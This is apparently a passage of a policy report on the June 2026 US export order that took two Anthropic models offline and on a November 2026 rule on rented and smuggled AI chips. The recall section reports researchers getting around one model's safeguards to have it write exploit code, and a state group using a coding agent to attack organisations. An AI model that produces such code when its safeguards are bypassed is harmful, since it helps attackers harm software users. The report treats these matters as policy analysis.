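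Beijing may not need a new regulation to hold back a particular model. Its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 but did not publish a ban, and they could as easily advise a lab not to release its best weights. That would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 already in circulation, but it could keep foreign users from getting more capable models.

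## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, in a private letter rather than a published rule, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model.

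### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 refused fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that helps selected organisations find and fix flaws in their software.

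By Friday the government had heard that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

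At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export either model to any country or to give any foreign national access to it, including foreign nationals in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

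On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list has more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

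He ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. Mythos 5 at first returned only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic was still working with officials on access for its foreign partners, even though it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

### Two accounts of the bypass

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many found the same flaws, and all of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday evening could have switched to another model. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and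 approved its release.

Rozenshtein relies on David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, for the government's account. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious bypass, that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In his account, the export control was a last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

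Semafor reports that American officials also worried about Mythos 5 because they thought Anthropic had given it to partners too closely linked to China. They were apparently referring to a South Korean telecommunications company. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the White House had raised Chinese access in its talks with the company.

Anthropic gave much more detail than the government did. Its comparison with other models is a strong reply to the specific report, but a weaker one to the fear that someone would soon find a worse bypass, because Anthropic itself expected people to eventually discover methods that unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. But it also reports that the Commerce Department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

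The dispute ended with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trained to screen requests. Anthropic reports that it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

### Two legal grounds

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Lutnick relied on one provision each of the Export Control Reform Act and the Export Administration Regulations.

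The first was section 4817 of the Act, which covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on them, for example by telling one person that a licence is required. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

The wording creates a difficulty for the government. In the text reproduced by LegalFix, the controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, requires the President to set up a regular process, including public comment, in which several departments identify such technologies together. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (*Office of Rep. Liccardo's Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations (2026)*). The government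 could answer that an interim control would be nearly useless if it had to wait for months of consultation.

The second ground, section 744.22 of the Regulations, avoids that problem. It lets BIS notify a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item under the Regulations, including items that are not on a control list. BIS must see an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries such as Iran and North Korea. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025) sets a presumption of denial for applications for these licences. A British hospital that applied to regain access to Fable 5 would therefore probably have been refused, even if nobody suspected it of spying.

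Lutnick had used a rule about a short list of countries to restrict every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown thinks public evidence of the models' hacking ability gives the fear of military use some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for such a broad requirement. The Commerce Department could argue that the risk of diversion exists everywhere because a Russian officer could use an online model through a Dutch account. But an American account would work equally well, and the order did not restrict Americans' use of either model.

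### Is an answer an export?

Both provisions cover exports, reexports and transfers, so the government cannot rely on either if using a model over the internet is none of these. If a programmer in Paris asks Fable 5 to check some code, the weights stay on a server controlled by Anthropic, the programmer uses that server for a few seconds, and an answer arrives in France. Rozenshtein treats the weights, the answers and the access separately because the legal case is different for each.

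The weights are the easiest to control, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company may have needed some of them to fix the safeguards.

BIS has addressed access to software on remote servers in three advisory opinions:

| Year | Question | BIS's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Is renting out computing power over the internet an export? | No. It is a service, and the provider need not ask about customers' nationality |
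| 2011 | Does a foreign administrator who maintains a cloud provider's servers receive a deemed export of the customers' data? | No, but access to other controlled technology may need a licence |
| 2014 | Is it an export of software if a foreigner uses a program that stays on an American server? | No, even if the user is a foreign government and the program contains restricted encryption |

In the 2009 opinion, BIS reasoned that the provider does not send the customer any item, but added that a provider must still not knowingly help anyone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. The 2011 summary comes from the Export Compliance Training Institute. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years. Under the opinions' reasoning, a foreigner who uses Fable 5 does not receive an export of software.

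However, the opinions are binding only for the facts that BIS was asked about, and BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) contains the reservation that "there may be export of technology in this context". This reservation probably gives the government its best argument, because an AI model can return technical knowledge that the customer did not have, while an accounting program run from abroad returns the customer's own figures in a new form.

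The Regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. If Fable 5 explained to a foreigner how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation could count as an export of technology, but advice on a tax return could not. This theory supports controls on some answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not tell the dangerous answers from the rest, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers might help someone make.

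The government might instead argue that access to a model lets others copy it through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing model's answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the object code that a machine runs, but the deemed export rule still exempts object code. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The analogy is a little generous to Anthropic because distillation is a practical way to copy some of a model's abilities, though it doesn't copy the weights.

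In January, the House had also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote use. This suggests that House members thought BIS lacked that authority. The existing rules probably did not cover ordinary foreign use of Fable 5. A narrower order restricting only particular kinds of answers would have had a better chance of surviving in court.

Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). Legion is an American company with employees in Canada that makes software for lawyers, and it had built its product on Fable 5. It argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act. It also invoked a ban on restricting "informational materials" in a separate statute on emergency economic powers, which Lutnick had not relied on.

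The case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, does not appear to have produced a ruling. Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. It argued this successfully after loosening the encryption rules during Bernstein's case. Legion could reply that the department might issue a similar order again.

### A voluntary process with a threat behind it

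At a House hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications, but Kessler said is-informed letters don't need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). His answer is reasonable for section 744.22, which mentions no such process, but less convincing for section 4817.

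Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. But he said that evaluation was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Some Republicans also questioned the agency's priorities.

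On 2 June, ten days before Anthropic needed a licence, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose trusted partners for early use. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump had dropped a planned 90-day review after industry objected, and the final order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

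Kessler testified that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order. Because BIS could shut down their foreign sales, developers who hear this will not regard cooperation as entirely voluntary.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests that it took the order as a warning. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for official testing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have also accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems.

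By December 2026, the government had a standing framework for reviewing models before release, and it could still impose export controls quickly by is-informed letter, without adding an entry to the control list. Because these letters are private, outsiders cannot easily tell how often it has used them this way since June. After BIS removed the entry for model weights in November, developers had no published threshold on the control list to check their models against. Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS publish the technical features that worry it, using its holding category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would face the same rule.

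### What allies lost

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to both models without notice and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, usually had no contractual remedy. A British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The European Union had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency only days before, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. On 1 July the EU was still discussing with Anthropic how to get access.

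President Macron raised the order at the G7 summit in France the week after Lutnick issued it. He welcomed American recognition that advanced models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026). He and other leaders discussed giving trusted partners access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

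Many European politicians called for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data centres and data that their own countries control. The European Commission had published plans for this on 3 June, nine days before the order. The plans aim to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and to have about €422 billion invested in chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software over a decade. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the Commission had not decided where the money would come from, and that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard.

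The immediate harm to Europe was probably small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable 5 and still available, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their services. The commentary expected the order to end quickly, partly because a company that has to lock out its foreign researchers can hardly develop its next model. It did, but by then foreign governments had seen how easily Washington could impose such an order.

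### GPS and Galileo

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that allies will duplicate a vital service controlled by one state because they can never fully trust a promise to keep it running. They think the problem is worse for AI because foreign users have to trust private companies as well as a government.

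The comparison explains why Europeans want an alternative, but it is weaker evidence that they can build one. A navigation system does much the same job for decades, so Europe could catch up and then stay level at a fairly steady cost, whereas a leading AI model is out of date within months. Woodward and Rogoyski say the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. If matching the leaders cost €1 billion today and that trend held, it would cost between €32 billion (2⁵) and €525 billion (3.5⁵) in five years. A European model would also still run on AI chips that fall under American export controls.

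Europe could settle for less than parity. Just as a phone can use both Galileo and GPS, a company can keep a second model ready in case it loses access to the first. The backup only has to be good enough to keep, for example, a hospital's software working. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this partial independence for most countries: running models on their own computers, keeping open-weight models in reserve, sharing capacity with neighbours and negotiating guarantees of access.

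Allies also have leverage, since American AI depends on foreign suppliers, including Dutch makers of lithography machines. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe increase its leverage by hosting data centres for American companies. In May, Anthropic was so short of computing power that it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at a competitor's site.

### Did the order help China?

In July the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued that ad hoc American controls on AI models could help China. An unpredictable supplier gives customers a reason to look elsewhere, and Chinese companies offer capable models that anyone can download and keep. The German Marshall Fund reports that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did, so foreign users had alternatives that the order could not restrict.

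The argument needs some care, because eighteen days is too short for many customers to move. Chinese models also carry a risk. The Peterson Institute itself warns, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, that countries relying on them are exposed if Beijing stops allowing new releases, and by October Beijing had drafted rules that might let it do so. But a company can keep a model it has already downloaded whatever Beijing decides, and for many buyers that is a better guarantee than any American company can offer for a model it hosts.

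There is still a serious case for what Lutnick did. Foreign misuse was a real risk: in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. A public rule takes months, and a hacker can exploit a bypass the day it is discovered. Access is also easy to restore, so a mistaken shutdown would interrupt service for only a few weeks, whereas waiting might let an attacker into a power grid. In June 2026, days before the order, Amodei himself wrote that the government should be able to block a model that independent assessment found unacceptably risky.

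That case depends on the shutdown having denied attackers capabilities they could not get from other models. If other models could do the same work, the shutdown mostly hurt defenders, who had been using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to repair software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar objection in an open letter two days after the order.

### Danger or a quarrel?

The ban fits the explanation that Washington wanted to limit a danger. It covered all foreigners, including allies, and ended with a better safeguard and a promise of more testing. Washington had asked for no trade concession, and the British and Japanese users it cut off were no military threat.

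The order's main flaw as a safety measure was that it left Americans free to use the models, although American criminals can attack hospitals as well as foreign criminals can. AI Frontiers plausibly suggests that officials may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because no law let them do it directly. They knew from the company's position, or soon learned, that a ban on foreigners would stop the model for everyone. If that explanation is right, the order's restriction to foreigners reflects the limits of American law more than the officials' motive.

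The models' hacking abilities do not readily explain why the order targeted Anthropic, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Early in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and telling federal agencies to stop using its products. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move".

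On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the earlier blacklisting of Anthropic, ruling that it was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin called the government's record supporting the blacklisting "slim". The ruling makes it more plausible that officials would misuse a security power against Anthropic, but it did not concern the export order.

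OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is some evidence that the order was not simply a vendetta against Anthropic, since by then the government was also slowing down a company it was not fighting. However, it threatened Anthropic with prosecution but only made a request of OpenAI. Most likely, officials were really worried about hacking, and their bad relations with Anthropic made them quicker to coerce the company and slower to believe its explanations.

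The relative-power explanation accounts for Lutnick's references to Chinese and Russian intelligence but not for the loss of access in London and Tokyo. The leverage explanation fits what followed the order better than it fits the order itself. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes an administration that judged partners by how they could help America win the AI race and continued to decide which of them could have the best models. A European Commission spokesperson felt the need to say that EU law was "not up for negotiation".

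## Rented and diverted chips: the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies have had two main ways around the American limits on AI chips. They can get chips from smugglers, who buy them through a company in a country where the sale is legal and send them on to China, or they can rent chips located abroad over the internet. Renting was generally legal because BIS had treated access to computing power as a service since 2009. Buying chips for use abroad was harder because BIS had required licences for sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023. A Beijing lab that wanted to use Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia therefore had good reason to rent them instead of buying them.

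### How many chips reached China

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power were diverted to China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. That is close to the upper estimate of 1.15 million H100-equivalents for all the 910B and 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026.

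Most of SemiAnalysis's data is private, but part of its case uses customs statistics. If a factory in Taiwan ships a $400,000 AI server to a company in Malaysia, which resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, Taiwan records a sale to Malaysia, while China records a purchase from Taiwan because it classifies imports by origin. Each such server widens the gap between the two countries' figures. By value, China reports 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports shipping to China. The buyer in Shenzhen has broken American law but not necessarily Chinese law, and may have little reason to lie to Chinese customs.

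The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling. The ratio is so high partly because Taiwan ships few servers to China directly. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that trade statistics never match perfectly and that the customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. They use prices to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. The servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, more than the average for servers going to the United States. A server with eight leading AI chips costs about that much, and an ordinary one costs far less. From these prices, they find at least $11 billion of diverted goods in 2026.

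At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, which would draw about 0.3 gigawatts at the H100's rate. The public figures for 2026 therefore account for roughly a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate has to come from earlier years, other routes and data that outsiders can't check. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is re-exports from the United States. Some of those may have been legal, since licensed H200s also had to pass through the United States on their way to China. The firm also sells the underlying data, so it has some interest in people finding it alarming.

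Other evidence suggests smaller numbers, at least for earlier years. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They relied heavily on reported cases, which helps explain the wide range. At 140,000 chips a year, smuggling 1.1 million would take more than seven years. Either smuggling has grown a lot since 2024 or one of the estimates is far from the true number.

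Prosecutions show more about how chips are diverted than about how many are. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Members of the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected to an American server maker with diverting machines through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of them. The defendants allegedly set up dummy servers for auditors to inspect.

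Nvidia denied for years that anyone was diverting its best chips to China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this Huang's first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia and that American investigators suspect of diverting chips. Huang said that he learned of the investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers still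 in their boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Huang also argued that Nvidia follows the rules but can't control where its chips go. It sells them to computer makers, which build the servers and sell them to data centres and cloud companies. This is a fair description of the industry, but it also casts doubt on Nvidia's earlier assurances, since the company can't have known that no chips were leaking.

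Rented chips are even harder to count because they never leave Malaysia or Singapore, so they appear in trade statistics as ordinary imports. SemiAnalysis leaves them out of its $11 billion figure. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up work on their models (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), but he gave no total, and there is none in the trade data.

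### What the rule controls

The November rule's main new control requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies if the computing power will go to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any other arms-embargoed country. Under the Export Administration Regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from deliberate ignorance. BIS reviews applications case by case.

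BIS wrote that the rule applies to data centres "wherever located", so a data centre in Norway with a large Chinese customer is covered. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the rule too narrowly, as restricting exports to data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12 million TPP in total. In H100s:

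12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP. A lab with 757 of them could have done the same work in about five months. The threshold is therefore low enough to catch most serious training, though a lab willing to take longer could still train a useful model below it.

The control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS considers them a smaller security threat. The exemption matters to ByteDance and other Chinese internet companies, which need many chips for such systems.

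The other main control requires a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

The rule also closes a route in which a company designs its own AI chip and orders it from a factory such as TSMC, without smuggling or renting any chips. Since January 2025, factories and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, unless the designer is approved or they have specific evidence to the contrary. The new rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. Without this change, a Chinese company would have had a reason to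 set up a design firm in Singapore.

### A Malaysian operator with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Johor bought 4,000 H100s in 2025 and rents 1,500 of them to an AI lab in Beijing. The rented chips have a combined TPP of 1,500 × 15,832 = 23.7 million, almost twice the threshold. Because the service began before the rule, the company has 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, which gives it until 17 February 2027. If it continues the service after that without a licence, it will "face future export restrictions".

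The company might try to change the arrangement instead:

| What the lab rents | TPP | Licence because of the tenant? |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s at one site | 11.98 million | No |
| 500 H100s at each of three linked sites | 23.7 million | Yes |
| 500 H100s from each of three unconnected operators | 7.9 million each | No, if none has other large Chinese tenants |
| 1,500 H100s to recommend products to shoppers | 23.7 million | No |

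Sites count as linked if their networks let them share work and data as a single system. Renting through the lab's subsidiary in Singapore doesn't avoid the rule, because coverage depends on the ultimate parent. Renting through a reseller doesn't avoid it either if the operator knows who is behind the reseller, since the rule covers indirect access.

The obvious gap is that a customer can split the order among three operators. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work across several, and that checks on customers work poorly unless providers share information. The gap is smaller for training large models, which works best when the chips have fast links to each other, but a lab can run a finished model for its users or try out ideas on scattered groups of 500 chips with little loss.

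If the Johor company now wants 2,000 newer chips, its supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. Dropping the Beijing lab would make approval more likely but wouldn't remove the requirement. An American company next door could receive the same chips without a licence if it had no large Chinese tenants.

### Why the rule follows the chip

BIS could have declared that giving a Chinese company remote access to a chip is an export. That would have contradicted its advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 and affected the related dispute over access to AI models. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley judges that the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position considerably without overturning it.

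The rule relies on BIS's authority over the chip itself. Shipping an H100 to Johor is plainly an export, and BIS can set conditions on the chip's use. The regulations also treat a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer that may need a licence. If the Johor company takes on its Beijing tenant a year after buying the chips, BIS can therefore argue that the chips have a new end use.

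This argument is weaker for data centres that already had Chinese tenants. If nothing about the service has changed, it is hard to say what has been transferred. That may be why BIS threatened to withhold future chips instead of calling the service illegal. Morrison Foerster also considers BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The threat may be enough in practice, because a data centre that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

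The larger limitation is that the rule applies only to chips outside the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. A Beijing lab that lost access to its chips in Johor could therefore rent the same model in Texas.

### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access itself. BIS could then require a licence to rent a chip, wherever the chip was and whenever the data centre had bought it. The Act would also strengthen the government's defence if anyone challenged the November rule in court. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December.

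Three other bills were closer. In July, congressional leaders moved to add them to the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips.
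- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American limits on chipmaking tools.

Scott approved adding three chip bills, apparently the same ones, to the defence bill on the day Huang testified. This was the last approval the measures needed from congressional negotiators, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

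The administration already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, so the AI Overwatch Act would mainly stop the president from agreeing to license them in exchange for concessions in the next round of talks.

### Checking where a chip is

Export controls assume that someone can find out where a chip went and who is using it, but Ansari observes that the controls themselves provide no means of doing so. Location checks are meant to supply part of the answer. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time taken sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

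Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is near the server that contacted it. A slow reply may only mean a bad connection, so the system needs servers near every large data centre. A smuggler could keep a stolen chip offline, and the check would then show only that it was missing. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also use a machine in Johor to send the reply for a chip in Shenzhen. That would be difficult and probably not worth the effort for a small reseller, but a government might manage it.

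The check becomes more powerful if chips that fail to respond to it stop working. Foreign buyers would have good reason to dislike this, since it would let Washington shut down their data centres. Chinese officials, who have already complained about alleged security holes in the H20, would surely object to a chip that really could be shut down this way.

Location checks would not detect renting, because the Johor company's chips would pass every check while the Beijing lab used them. To detect it, regulators need to know what the chips are doing. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who rented how many chips and for how long. Ansari also cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has tested it systematically against customers trying to disguise their work. The November rule would be harder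 to enforce, because inspectors would have to distinguish training a recommender system from training a language model.

Chips that count their own calculations could give better evidence, but one estimate cited by Ansari is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be four more years before enough of them were in use. A location check is more practical in the near term, and it would have been useful with a customer like Megaspeed, whose servers Nvidia's staff could see but not open.

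### First effects and objections

The rule disrupted business before anyone could have obtained a licence under it. Nanos and colleagues cite Korean press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for such projects.

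These reports cover only the first two weeks, and some shipments may resume once BIS starts granting licences. But they resemble what Crosignani and colleagues found after earlier controls, when American suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that were not on any list. An Indonesian university with no Chinese partners may now wait months for its servers because a supplier does not want to take the risk.

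Much of the rule's burden falls on the five countries, and the exclusion for American companies puts local firms at a further disadvantage. A Malaysian cloud company has to apply for a licence to import chips that Microsoft or Google can bring into Malaysia without one. BIS presumably trusts American companies more because it can punish them more easily, but the exclusion still gives them an advantage in a growing market, as the economic-rivalry explanation would predict. Governments in the region could reasonably ask why they face a licence requirement when the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes is the largest source of diverted chips, has not stopped diversion at home.

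BIS may also struggle to enforce the rule. Its staff have to process applications for five more countries, and someone has to check that a data centre's declared tenants are its real ones. In 2025 a single BIS export control officer reportedly covered all of Southeast Asia. Most of the checking will therefore fall to chip sellers and data-centre operators, who lose money whenever they discover a forbidden customer. The threat of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion is meant to get foreign governments to share the work, and it could succeed with Malaysia or Thailand, which export a great deal to the United States.

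### Four days after a resignation, three days before a summit

Huang resigned on 12 November, BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

The scandal probably explains the rule's timing but not its contents. Officials can't have written a 132-page rule in four days, and lawyers had long expected something like it. Congress had also been applying pressure before the scandal, through the House vote in January and the defence bill amendments in July. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes how Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi when the two leaders met in September.

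The best evidence for the domestic-politics explanation is an odd sentence in the press release, in which BIS attributed the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over overseas sales of Nvidia's chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly defended selling the H20 to China, so officials who wanted tighter controls may have bypassed the Commerce Department while Nvidia was too weak to object. The department may also have wanted to make clear that the rule was not its idea.

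Lutnick may soon have to explain this to Congress. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

Leverage over China is a less convincing explanation. A government that wanted a concession from Xi could have threatened the rule before the summit and offered to hold it back. Washington instead put the rule into effect on the day of the meeting. By early December there was no sign that it had offered to suspend the rule, although it had suspended the Affiliates Rule. Case-by-case review still leaves room for a quieter bargain, since officials could approve more Chinese tenants if relations improved. The 90-day deadline also falls five weeks after the truce on rare earths is due to expire, so the two sides could still add the rule to those talks.
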